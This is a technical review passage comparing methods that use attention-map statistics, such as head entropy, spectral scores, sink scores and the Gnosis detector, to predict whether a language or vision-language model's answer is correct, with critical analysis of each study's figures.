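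It is also less clear that the trace measures how far a pattern moves when its scores change, as Ostmeier and colleagues take it to. If every score gets an independent random nudge of typical size ε, the average squared distance that the weights move is ε²‖J‖², where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm. This distance is smaller for four tokens than for two. But if the nudges are normally distributed, the average sum of the absolute changes is larger for four tokens, at about 0.69ε compared with 0.56ε for two. The claim therefore depends on how one measures distance, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either measure. The size of a real training step also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which the researchers acknowledge they don't measure.

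Averaging attention entropy over all heads tests the predicted direction without training a probe. If high entropy always marks an unsettled pattern, this average should be higher for wrong answers. Ostmeier and colleagues found that it was on average, with a mean AUROC of 0.74 across five models and five collections. In the same test, the diagonal score of Sriramanan and colleagues reached 0.69, and the entropy of the model's next-token predictions reached 0.65. But the AUROC for attention entropy varied widely between models. It was 0.80 to 0.82 for the three Qwen3 models, 0.73 for Gemma-4-12B and only 0.54 for Llama-3.1-8B.

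A trained probe reached 0.88 on trivia with the same Llama model, so its attention heads do contain information about correctness, but not all in the direction the theory predicts. Ostmeier and colleagues leave the difference as an open question, but note that the signal is strongest in models that write out reasoning before they answer, which Llama-3.1-8B does not do by default.

### Divergence from an even spread

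Van Dijk's method closely resembles Head Entropy. It replaces the entropy with the divergence from an even spread (log n minus the Shannon entropy), and also uses one average per head as input to a penalized logistic regression.

The tests covered Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B. AUROC was about 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.78 to 0.80 on HotpotQA. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 0.89 to 0.91. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 0.95 for Qwen3-4B, and 0.77 and 0.79 for the other two models.

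Some of these figures may be unreliable. The trivia results for Llama and Mistral match to three decimal places in AUROC, accuracy and calibration error, including the standard deviations, probably because of a copying mistake. Each TruthfulQA run used only 272 questions, fewer than the 672 heads in Llama-3.2-3B. Calibration error was 0.20 to 0.22 on TruthfulQA and below 0.10 on the other three datasets.

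Van Dijk also compares the method with earlier detectors, using scores from other papers. On HotpotQA with Mistral-7B, the method scores 0.78, compared with 0.71 for the topological score and 0.70 for two methods that compare several sampled answers. On TruthfulQA, it scores 0.906, compared with 0.829 for a spectral method, but the tasks were different. Van Dijk had the model pick a letter from a list of options, while the spectral study had it write an answer.

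The signal seems to come from many heads. In the trivia test with Llama-3.2-3B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.858. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights and retraining raised it slightly, to 0.872, so the remaining heads must carry much the same information. Van Dijk places the signal mainly in the middle layers. The middle third contains 54% of the heads that the probe selected in Llama and 46% in Mistral, but only 36% in Qwen, no more than the last third. The middle layers may be the best place to look, but the other layers can nearly replace them, since leaving out the middle layers in the Llama test reduced the AUROC only to 0.844.

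The evidence that the signal is concentrated on factual words is weaker. Van Dijk sorted 1,445 generated words by type and found that named entities, such as people and places, made up 73% of those with a divergence above the 99th percentile. About 15 words fall above that cutoff, so the 73% is probably 11 words. Named entities were also 67% of the whole sample, since trivia answers consist largely of names. Names had a higher average divergence than other content words, but this doesn't show that divergence at a name separates a right answer from a wrong one.

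Another result conflicts with the untrained version of Head Entropy, which assumes that wrong answers have more evenly spread attention. Van Dijk took the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of the divergence for each answer. Wrong answers tended to have higher values, most clearly at the 99th percentile, which means that their most concentrated rows were more extreme. Van Dijk's hypothesis allows for both patterns, with even attention where the model lacks knowledge and sharp attention where misleading tokens draw it in.

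Both findings could be true, since one is about averages and the other is about extremes. Length may also contribute, since the divergence grows with n and longer answers in the trivia test were more often wrong. Ranking shorter answers as more likely to be correct, using length alone, gives an AUROC of 0.64.

### Spectral scores and the diagonal

*LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti et al., 2024) introduced the diagonal score, which averages the logarithm of tokens' attention to themselves over all heads of a layer. It derived the score from the determinant of the attention map, and later work used eigenvalues. Both normally depend on every entry of a matrix, but in a causal attention map they depend only on the diagonal, because every entry above it is zero. The paper reported that its methods ran up to 450 times faster than some alternatives.

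Take a map for three tokens with the rows (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). A number λ is an eigenvalue if subtracting it from each diagonal entry makes the determinant zero. Since the map is triangular, with only zeros above the diagonal, the condition is

(1 − λ)(0.2 − λ)(0.3 − λ) = 0

and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.2 and 0.3. The weights 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 play no part. If the third token moved most of its attention from the first token to the second, so that its row became (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), every eigenvalue would stay the same. So would the log-determinant, which is log 1 + log 0.2 + log 0.3, or −2.81.

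The *LLM-Check* score therefore measures only how much attention tokens give themselves. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* interprets consistently high self-attention as a sign that the model is building coherently on its previous inference. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, because a token that gives itself 0.9 of the attention weight in a head has only 0.1 left for everything before it, so it takes very little from earlier steps in that head. Information from earlier steps can still reach the token through other heads and lower layers, but the score doesn't measure this.

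In 2025, Binkowski and colleagues proposed LapEigvals, which uses the eigenvalues of a Laplacian. They suspected that hallucinations arise when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information between tokens, and Laplacians are a standard tool for finding bottlenecks in networks. Theirs is

L = D − A

where A is the attention map and D is a diagonal matrix of the average weights that tokens receive. L is triangular as well, so each eigenvalue is simply a token's average weight received minus its self-attention. In the example the eigenvalues are 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, 0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05 and 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. The last token always gets 0, because only the token itself can attend to it.

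LapEigvals keeps the largest 5 to 100 eigenvalues from each head, compresses the combined eigenvalues to 512 numbers, and trains a logistic regression on them. Binkowski and colleagues compared it with two other probes, one using the log-determinant of each head and the other using the largest eigenvalues of the attention maps. LapEigvals had the highest AUROC in 14 of 18 combinations of model and question dataset. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.889, against 0.842 for the log-determinants and 0.843 for the attention-map eigenvalues. Its score stayed between 0.882 and 0.895 across four differently worded prompts. A probe on all layers did better than one on the best single layer.

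*MMD-Flagger* (Mitsuzawa and Garreau, 2025) compared similar features across repeated samples, without a trained classifier, and got AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.74.

LapEigvals predicts errors well, but this doesn't support the bottleneck hypothesis. Laplacian eigenvalues can reveal a bottleneck in a network whose links run both ways, because the matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues depend on how all the links fit together. The Laplacian in LapEigvals is triangular, so each eigenvalue depends only on one token's column. Two attention maps can therefore have quite different routes between tokens and identical eigenvalues, as long as each token receives the same average attention and gives itself the same weight in both. The gain over the eigenvalues of the attention map itself must come from the column averages, because they are all that the Laplacian adds.

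### How much attention each token receives

Binkowski and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves in 2026. Their method, SinkProbe, drops the self-attention term and keeps only each head's largest column averages, or sink scores. They tested it against the earlier methods on four models and seven question sets, using the same kind of probe for every method except the raw diagonal score. The table shows AUROC on TriviaQA for two of the models.

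| Score | What it takes from each map | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal score, no probe | Self-attention, combined over all heads | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Log-determinants | Self-attention, one number per head | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Eigenvalues of the map | Largest self-attention weights | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| LapEigvals | Largest values of attention received minus self-attention | 0.82 | 0.86 |
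| Lookback ratio | Attention to prompt against answer | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Topological score | Length of the tree from prompt to answer | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SinkProbe | Largest averages of attention received | 0.84 | 0.88 |

Across all collections, the unaided diagonal score ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, well above the 0.49 to 0.59 that the same group had found a year earlier. Raw scores apparently depend a lot on details of the setup.

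SinkProbe came first in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and collection, but its lead was usually about 0.01, while its scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.05 between parts of the data. The four methods at the bottom of the table score about the same. The larger improvement comes from replacing self-attention alone with any measure of where the rest of the attention goes. On a collection of mathematics word problems, however, the log-determinants led with Llama-3.2-3B, scoring 0.81 against 0.76 for SinkProbe.

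The sink scores also hint at what the probe uses. With a penalty on its weights, the probe for Llama-3.2-3B kept only 38 of 6,720 scores on GSM8K and 204 on NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions. In each head, the token with the highest score almost always belongs to the prompt and is usually the start token. Performance improved markedly when Binkowski and colleagues added the next few highest scores. From the third rank on, the tokens with these scores increasingly come from the model's answer, especially in mathematics.

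Binkowski and colleagues then looked at the value vectors, which are small for ordinary sinks. The scores that contributed most to the probe's predictions tended to come from tokens with large value vectors, so attention to these tokens changes the hidden states. The pattern did not hold in every layer, and the researchers present it as a correlation.

This finding makes "sink" a doubtful name for what the probe detects. A sink attracts attention regardless of its content, but a column average is high for any token that later tokens attend to. For example, in a math solution, a number that several later steps reuse would get a high sink score because it is relevant.

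## The evidence that attention maps do not show whether an answer is right

Most of the good results so far come from probes that researchers trained on thousands of labelled answers. A person looking at an attention map has no such probe. Mann and colleagues found almost no relation between the shape of the attention and whether the answer was right in three vision–language models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B), which answer questions about images. People often draw these models' attention as a heat map over the picture, and the study tested the assumption that an answer deserves more trust when the attention forms one tight spot on the right object.

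### 3,090 questions about images

A vision–language model divides an image into small squares called patches, and its heads attend to patches much as they attend to words. For each layer, Mann and colleagues averaged the attention over heads and answer tokens to produce one map of the image. They computed each map's Shannon entropy and a fragmentation score, the number of separate regions of strong attention minus one.

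The pooled set had 3,090 questions. POPE supplied 1,000 of them, which are yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, designed to detect when models report objects that aren't there. Another 2,000 were about counting or spatial relations, and 90 were open-ended.

The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for fragmentation (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (−0.047 to 0.024). If right and wrong answers are equally common and the statistics are normally distributed, even the values farthest from zero in these intervals correspond to an AUROC of about 0.52 or 0.53. On POPE alone, these statistics had an AUROC between 0.501 and 0.505 for all three models.

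The researchers also trained classifiers on correctness labels to look for patterns that a correlation would miss. One, an ensemble of decision trees, used 11 features of the averaged maps, including each layer's entropy and fragmentation. It classified 52% to 55% of answers correctly, where guessing would give 50% on balanced labels. The other, a neural network, used the whole averaged map from each of LLaVA's 32 layers. Its AUROC on POPE was 0.725, compared with 0.956 for a probe on the hidden states of LLaVA's best layer.

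The gap between 0.725 and 0.956 may overstate the difference between attention and hidden states. The attention network had 18,432 inputs, compared with 4,096 entries in a LLaVA hidden state, and was trained on at most 800 questions because the researchers kept a fifth of POPE's 1,000 for testing. The hidden-state results also varied widely across models and layers. The best layer scored 0.971 in Qwen2-VL but only 0.738 in PaliGemma, and a linear probe on LLaVA's last layer scored 0.620, less than the attention network. The 0.620 is puzzling because the paper recommends monitoring LLaVA at layer 31, which is the last layer when the count starts at 0.

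Other signals that take little compute also do poorly on POPE. PaliGemma's confidence in its own answer had an AUROC of 0.554 there, but 0.892 on VQAv2, a collection of general questions about photographs. A score near chance on POPE is therefore weak evidence about attention in particular. The pooled correlations are better evidence because about two-thirds of the pooled questions came from outside POPE.

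### Focused but wrong, scattered but right

In one example, PaliGemma wrongly answered "No" when asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, although its attention formed a single region on the dog, with an entropy among the lowest 15% in the dataset. Mann and colleagues also examined 100 of LLaVA's errors on POPE. In about 15% of them, the attention was tightly focused on the relevant object. In one such case, it was focused on a chair, but the model answered that there was no chair.

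About 22% of correct answers showed the opposite mismatch, with attention scattered across the image. Most of these answers were to questions about the whole scene, such as whether it was a rainy day, which a model can answer from the general look of a picture. Counting questions cause a different problem because attention should be split among the objects being counted. Shown three baseball players, LLaVA attended to three separate regions but answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. A monitor that treated fragmented attention as a warning would have flagged both this answer and a correct "Three".

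These examples show only that focused attention doesn't guarantee a right answer. Focus would still be a useful signal if, for example, attention were focused in 60% of right answers and only 15% of wrong ones. The case against the assumption therefore depends on the correlations between attention and correctness.

Mann and colleagues suggest that the correlations are near zero because focused attention helps on some questions and hurts on others. Suppose a test has 100 questions about objects and 100 about whole scenes, and the model's attention is focused on half of each and scattered on the rest. On objects, the model gets 80% right with focused attention and 60% with scattered attention. On scenes, the figures are reversed. The model gets 70% right overall with either kind of attention, so the pooled correlation is zero even though attention predicts accuracy within each group. This can't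 fully explain the result, because the statistics were also at chance on POPE alone, where the questions are about objects.

Another explanation is that most mistakes happen after attention has brought in the information from the image. Masking the most attended patches lowers accuracy, so the models need this information, but later steps can process it wrongly. To locate these steps, Mann and colleagues measured the right word's lead in score over its closest rival after each layer. At the layer where the image had the most influence, the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, accounted for 82% of the growth in this lead in LLaVA but only 48% in PaliGemma. The explanation therefore fits LLaVA better than PaliGemma, yet entropy and fragmentation predicted whether an answer was right equally poorly in both.

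### Untrained scores on text

Simple attention scores can also fail on text. In *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025) compared their own trained detector with several untrained scores, including the attention eigenvalue score of Sriramanan and colleagues, which depends only on how much each token attends to itself. The table shows the eigenvalue score's AUROC next to that of token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about each next word. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

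| Model | TriviaQA, attention | TriviaQA, token entropy | MMLU-Pro, attention | MMLU-Pro, token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

The attention score was worse than token entropy in all eight comparisons, by 0.09 to 0.23. Token entropy also needs no access to attention weights, so there would be no reason to use the attention score alone on these tasks.

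Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026) got better results with the same score. In *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, the later version of the Head Entropy paper, they report an average AUROC of 0.88 on competition mathematics but only 0.55 on claim verification. The average over five collections was 0.77 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.50 for Llama-3.1-8B. They used a single layer, four-fifths of the way up the model, which may explain part of the difference from Ghasemabadi and Niu's figures.

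A score can also work on each subject separately but do poorly when subjects are mixed. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, researchers wrote answers to questions about multiplication, historical dates and word counts, made some of the numbers wrong, and had Llama-3.1-8B read them. For the largest errors, the self-attention score had an AUROC of 0.86 on multiplication, 0.75 on history and 0.65 on counting, but 0.60 on all three together. These results come from whichever layer did best on the test data, so they somewhat overstate how well the score works.

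Mixing subjects makes errors harder to detect because the typical score differs more between subjects than between right and wrong answers. A correct answer about history can score worse than a wrong answer to a multiplication problem. To correct for this, the researchers made six copies of each answer, raising or lowering the number by 1, 2 or 5. They subtracted the copies' average score from the answer's score and divided the result by the copies' standard deviation. For the smallest errors, this raised the AUROC on the mixed questions from 0.55 to 0.89. The correction requires six more passes through the model, and it isn't obvious how to alter an answer that is a paragraph of text.

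### When the sign reverses

Some untrained scores tend to rank right answers above wrong ones on one task and below them on another. The average lookback ratio did this in tests by Ostmeier and colleagues. If a high ratio (more attention to the prompt) counts as a sign of a right answer, its AUROC is 0.72 on TriviaQA but 0.38 on competition mathematics. A model solving a long problem has to use its own earlier steps, so heavy attention to the prompt may mean that it attends too little to them. Length may also contribute, because the ratio tends to rise as the model writes more and wrong solutions may be longer.

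The direction of the self-attention score also depends on the kind of error. In the geometric study, incoherent responses were made by repeating an answer several times with conflicting numbers. The score's AUROC for detecting them was 0.00 on multiplication and history and 0.13 on counting. For responses that stopped too early, it was 0.92 to 0.99. Length probably explains both results. A token late in a long text has more tokens to attend to, so its self-attention tends to be lower. If every token spread its attention evenly, the average logarithm of self-attention would be −1.51 for a text of 10 tokens and −2.76 for one of 40.

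Untrained scores based on hidden states have the same problem. In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, one score that averages the final layer's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.75 for Qwen3-8B but 0.35 for Qwen3-1.7B, a model from the same family.

The clearest reversal comes from a task where attending to a statement's content is a mistake. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, but models often answered no when X was false. In one prompt, the user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B answered no and pointed out that the pope was Urban II and the rulers were Muslim.

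For each false claim, Nguyen and Salim measured how much attention the last token of the prompt gave to the claim, averaged over all heads and layers. In all ten models, this share was higher on average when the answer was wrong, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. The difference was largest in Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, at 7.1% for wrong answers and 3.8% for right ones. In Llama 3.2 3B, where the difference was not significant, both were 1.5%. Longer claims receive more total attention, but the same nine differences remained significant after the researchers controlled for length. They report averages for each group, which don't show how well the share would rank individual answers. Some averages also come from few errors, such as 23 for Llama 3.3 70B.

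Nguyen and Salim argue that the models confuse two tasks, checking the fact when they should confirm the belief. In their sample of written reasoning about false claims, answers that checked the fact were right 25% of the time, and answers that didn't were right 76% of the time. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief.

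*Attention Satisfies* found that more attention to a question's key words was associated with right answers, whereas in this task it is associated with wrong ones. The key words here may instead be "I believe", with the claim as a distraction. But to choose the right words, a monitor would have to identify which task the user intended, which is what the models got wrong.

### Attending to the right option

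Entropy and fragmentation measure how spread out or broken up attention is, but not whether it falls in a useful place. *Mind's Eye* (Sinha, Kanade and colleagues, 2026) measured where attention falls. Its benchmark has 800 visual puzzles of eight kinds, including mental rotation and paper folding, and each image includes several possible answers. People got about 80% right, while the best models scored below 50%.

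The researchers measured how much attention fell on the correct option while the model wrote out its reasoning on 200 of these puzzles. They averaged the last layer's attention weights over heads. The correlation between attention on the correct option and answering correctly was 0.34, or 0.41 after correcting for attention that collects on background patches. When the model answered correctly, an average of 24% of its attention was on the correct option and 16% on each of the others. When it answered wrongly, the option it chose got 18% and the correct option 17%, a difference that could be due to chance.

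Sinha and colleagues conclude that the models can often find the relevant part of an image but can't reason about it reliably. As evidence, they report that accuracy was only 35.7% in the quarter of puzzles where the correct option got the most attention. This figure doesn't fit their other results. The model solved 87 of the 200 puzzles (43.5%), and since attention to the correct option correlated positively with accuracy, accuracy in the top quarter should normally be higher than that. If attention is normally distributed among both solved and unsolved puzzles, with the averages and spreads they report, accuracy in the top quarter would be about 75%. The 35.7% may be a mistake, so it is weak evidence that attending to the right place doesn't help much.

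The statistic also can't detect errors in practice, because computing it requires knowing the correct option. A monitor could instead measure attention to the option the model chose, which averaged 24% when the model was right and 18% when it was wrong. Under the same bell-curve assumption, that would give an AUROC of about 0.71. This is a rough estimate from 200 puzzles, but it is far better than the results for entropy and fragmentation in the study by Mann and colleagues.

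When the models' written reasoning referred to a particular figure, such as "option A", on average only 18% of the attention went to that figure's region. So the text may describe a careful comparison of shapes while most of the attention is elsewhere.

### Does averaging over heads explain the failures?

Defenders of attention statistics respond to the near-zero results by pointing out that Mann and colleagues averaged over heads, while the best results come from methods that keep heads separate and use labels to learn what each one indicates. Averaging can remove a signal that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. For example, suppose an image has two patches and a layer has two heads. On right answers, head A puts all its weight on the first patch and head B splits its weight evenly. On wrong answers, they swap roles. The average map is 0.75 and 0.25 in both cases, so no statistic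 computed from it can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but either head alone always could.

The result also depends on whether one computes entropy before or after averaging the heads' attention maps. Two heads that each attend to a different single patch have the same average map as two heads that both split their weight evenly between those two patches. The entropy of the average map is therefore the same in both cases, even though the individual heads' entropies differ. Ostmeier and colleagues computed each head's entropy first, while Mann and colleagues averaged the maps first.

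The table compares the main results. "Before" means the researchers averaged or summed the heads' weights before computing the statistic, and "after" means they computed the statistic for each head first. For attention to a chosen region, the order makes no difference.

| Statistic | Heads combined | Trained on labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and fragmentation (Mann and colleagues) | Before | No | Correlations of −0.012 and 0.001 |
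| 11 features of the map (Mann and colleagues) | Before | Yes | 52–55% accuracy |
| Whole map from 32 layers (Mann and colleagues) | Before | Yes | AUROC 0.725 |
| Attention to the correct option (Sinha and colleagues) | Either | No | Correlation of 0.34 |
| Attention to a false claim (Nguyen and Salim) | Either | No | Higher on wrong answers in 10 of 10 models |
| Self-attention (Binkowski and colleagues) | After | No | AUROC 0.49–0.59 |
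| Self-attention (Binkowski and colleagues) | Never | Yes | AUROC 0.69–0.85 |
| Entropy (Ostmeier and colleagues) | After | No | AUROC 0.74 |
| Entropy (Ostmeier and colleagues) | Never | Yes | AUROC 0.87 |

The two self-attention results support the reply because they use the same quantity on the same answers. However, Binkowski and colleagues both separated the heads and trained on labels, so their comparison doesn't show which change mattered more.

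An experiment by Ghasemabadi and Niu comes closer to isolating the effect of averaging. They trained a network on attention maps alone, and it reached an AUROC of 0.92. When they replaced its learned way of combining heads and layers with a plain average and retrained it, it reached 0.85. When they kept the learned combination but removed the labels identifying each input's head and layer, it reached 0.90. Averaging lowered the AUROC, but a trained network can still do well with it. Their network computed features for each map before averaging, so averaging the maps themselves might lower the AUROC more.

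Averaging can't be the whole explanation for the near-zero results, because two other studies, one by Sinha and colleagues and one by Nguyen and Salim, also averaged over heads and still found a relation. Both teams measured attention to a region they had chosen for its meaning. The neural network of Mann and colleagues received the weight on every patch, so it also had information about location, and it did much better than the classifier that received mostly summaries of shape. Discarding location may therefore have hurt their simple statistics as much as averaging did.

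Attention maps do contain information about correctness, which settles part of the disagreement. Mann and colleagues accept this in light of their own result of 0.725. Their negative result covers only the sharpness and fragmentation of an averaged map, which is roughly what a person sees in a heat map. None of the positive results shows that a person could judge an answer by looking at a heat map.

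It is less clear whether analyzing heads separately would have made the image statistics better predictors of correctness. Mann and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the heads that contributed most directly to the output. Attention features then explained less than 1% of the variation in correctness for LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, and 8% for PaliGemma, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.28 and is not negligible. But the heads that contribute most to an answer need not be the ones that differ between right and wrong answers, and finding those would require training on correctness labels.

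Training doesn't solve the problem of reversed signs either. A probe learns which direction indicates an error on its training questions, but that direction can be wrong for other questions. The entropy probe of Ostmeier and colleagues did no better than the untrained average on a collection it was not trained on.

Researchers could test the reply directly on the same 3,090 image questions by training one probe on the entropy of each head and another on the entropy of the averaged map, with the same labels and number of questions. If the first probe did much better, averaging would be the main cause of the near-zero correlations. If both stayed near chance, the difference would more likely come from the images, the models or the use of entropy.

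## Compressing whole attention maps to a fixed size

Ghasemabadi and Niu designed their detector, Gnosis, to keep some of the information about where attention went, which is lost in a head's entropy, and about which head it came from, which is lost in an average over heads. Gnosis shrinks each attention map to a coarse version of fixed size and feeds these to a trained network along with the model's hidden states. The network outputs the probability that the answer is correct. Gnosis's results are the main evidence for a middle position, that attention helps predict errors when a trained network can use whole maps and combine them with other signals.

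For a text of 12,000 tokens, each of the 448 attention heads in Qwen3 1.7B produces a map with 144 million entries, or about 65 billion entries in total. Gnosis reduces every map to the same size, so the amount of computation in the network that follows doesn't depend on the length of the text.

### From maps to a probability

Gnosis takes the attention maps from one layer in five and divides each into a grid of 256 by 256 cells. Each cell summarizes the block of weights it covers. For a text of 512 tokens, each block would be two weights by two.

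Each grid has two descriptions. The first is a set of fixed statistics, including the entropy of the whole grid and of its rows and columns, the share of weight on or near the diagonal, and the average position and spread of the weight. It also includes a measure of how smooth or broken up the grid is, taken from a Fourier transform, which splits a picture into coarse and fine patterns. The second comes from a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, which slides learned filters across the grid and can respond to local patterns that nobody defined in advance.

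The descriptions go into a table with a row for each layer and a column for each head. Gnosis adds learned vectors that identify the layer and the head, since the same pattern may mean different things in different ones. Further convolutions mix each entry with its neighbors along the row and the column. Head numbers are arbitrary, so neighboring heads have nothing special in common, but the filters can still learn useful combinations for a particular model.

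Another learned step, pooling by multihead attention, reduces the table to one vector. It works like the attention inside a transformer. A few learned queries each assign a weight to every entry in the table and take the weighted sum, so some heads can count for more than others.

A separate branch compresses the hidden states of the model's last layer to 192 positions, extracts patterns over short and longer stretches of text, and pools the result into its own vector. A small network then computes the probability from both vectors. The attention branch has about 1.4 million parameters, the hidden-state branch 2.6 million, and all of Gnosis about 5 million. The language model stays unchanged.

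To train Gnosis, Ghasemabadi and Niu had each language model answer about 14,000 competition-style mathematics problems twice and 40,000 trivia questions once, and labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers. For gpt-oss-20B, the largest model they used, generating the answers and training took about 12 hours on two A100 graphics processors and cost about $25.

### Attention alone, hidden states alone, and both

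On competition mathematics, Gnosis reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.97 for four Qwen3 models and 0.85 for gpt-oss-20B. It scored 0.83 to 0.89 on TriviaQA and 0.74 to 0.83 on MMLU-Pro, which was not in its training data. It usually ranked answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was given the question and answer to judge, but Gemini scored higher on gpt-oss-20B's mathematics, at 0.92. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a 2025 model, so a current judge would probably do better.

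To measure how much attention contributed, Ghasemabadi and Niu trained versions of Gnosis for Qwen3 1.7B with only one of the two branches.

| Input | Mathematics | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention maps only | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Hidden states only | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

Attention alone did well on mathematics and MMLU-Pro, but combining the signals beat the better single signal only on mathematics. That gain was just 0.03 and may be partly due to chance. The paper's outcome percentages fit a test of 312 answers, of which 140 were right, 149 wrong and 23 missing. With 289 usable answers, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of nearly 0.02, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The TriviaQA test used 18,000 questions, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.87 is much more certain.

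The hidden-state branch may also be weaker than it could be, because it uses only the last layer. When Mann and colleagues tested LLaVA, a probe on the last layer did much worse than one on the best layer. If hidden states from a middle layer improved Gnosis too, attention might add nothing even on mathematics. The published ablations (tests that change or remove one part of a system) don't cover this, but they do show that a larger hidden-state branch scores 0.93 without any attention maps.

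*Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It compared networks trained on different internal signals from Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4, using questions with retrieved passages. Networks trained on hidden states did best for both models, and adding another signal to hidden states gave almost no gain. Combining signals helped only when all of them were weak.

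The same study found that its attention features favored answers that appeared word for word in the passage, whether or not they were true. When a wrong answer appeared in the passage, the verdicts that these features changed were right 11% of the time on the kind of question used in training and never on other kinds. For example, if a passage from an old article names a company's former director and the model repeats the name, the match would count in favor of the outdated answer.

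Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) report in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* that combining the signals does help. Their method, CHARM, turns a text into a graph whose points are tokens and whose links are determined by attention. The points and links carry numbers from both attention and activations (the model's internal values, such as hidden states). A graph neural network, which passes information along the links, then predicts errors. CHARM consistently outperformed other leading methods. Its design might explain the difference, because attention determines which tokens' activations the network combines. Gnosis summarizes attention and hidden states separately and joins them only at the end, when it can no longer match a link with the two tokens it connects.

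Gnosis's scores may also reflect plain features of the written answer, because none of its baselines is a classifier trained on those features. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models wrote conclusions from premises. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten features such as length and format predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, against 0.818 for hidden states. The wrong conclusions were often fragments, which are easy to recognize. Ghasemabadi and Niu kept only answers with a valid final result, which removes the crudest fragments but not every visible difference between right and wrong answers.

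### What the grid has to keep

The next table gives the AUROC of the attention branch with one part changed at a time. The scores are probably for mathematics, since the default's score matches the mathematics result above.

| Version of the attention branch | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default: 256 by 256 grid, one layer in five | 0.92 |
| 64 by 64 grid | 0.68 |
| 512 by 512 grid | 0.92 |
| All layers | 0.91 |
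| First and last layers only | 0.64 |
| Fixed statistics without the convolutional network | 0.92 |
| Convolutional network without the fixed statistics | 0.92 |
| No mixing between layers and heads | 0.84 |
| Plain average instead of learned pooling | 0.85 |
| No labels for layer and head | 0.90 |

Most layers seem to contain overlapping information, since using all of them did not improve results. The first and last layers are a poor substitute for the middle ones, which is consistent with van Dijk's results and with the layers that mattered most in Ostmeier and colleagues' work. The fixed statistics did as well as the convolutional network on mathematics, but worse on TriviaQA (0.75 against 0.79) and MMLU-Pro (0.76 against 0.79).

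The drop with a smaller grid is striking because that grid still has 4,096 cells per map. But it might miss a strong link between two tokens. At 12,000 tokens, each cell of even the larger 256 by 256 grid covers about 47 by 47 weights, or roughly 2,200. Suppose a token halfway through the text gives 0.9 of its attention to one distant token, while the tokens around it spread theirs evenly over about 6,000 tokens, giving each a weight of 0.00017. If the cell holds an average, the strong link adds 0.9/2,200, or about 0.0004, to its value.

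The link now adds very little in absolute terms, but its cell is still more than three times as high as the cells around it. On the 64 by 64 grid, each cell averages about 35,000 weights, and the link adds less than 0.00003, or about 15% of the background. On the 512 by 512 grid, it adds 0.0016, about ten times the background. Under averaging, a single strong link would therefore be hard to detect on a 64 by 64 grid and fairly easy to detect on a 256 by 256 grid, which fits the scores.

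If each cell held its largest weight instead, the link would stay at 0.9 on any grid, but a cell with one strong link would look the same as a cell with 47. The Gnosis paper calls the operation "adaptive pooling" without specifying averages or maxima. The steep drop at 64 fits averages better, but it could have another cause, such as a convolutional network whose settings suit larger grids.

Compression probably doesn't explain why attention did poorly on TriviaQA. In tests by Ostmeier and colleagues, a trivia question together with Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning and answer averaged about 340 tokens. At that length, each cell of the compressed map covers less than a two-by-two block of attention weights, so compression loses almost nothing.

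The fixed grid also changes what some statistics measure. In a 256-token text, a diagonal cell holds one token's attention to itself. In a 12,000-token text, it also includes attention to dozens of recent tokens, so "diagonal mass" measures attention over roughly the last sentence or two rather than self-attention.

### One number per head

The Head Entropy probe takes 448 numbers as input for Qwen3-1.7B. Gnosis's grids for the same model have five or six million cells, about half of them empty because of the causal mask. Yet on TriviaQA the Head Entropy probe has an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the attention branch of Gnosis.

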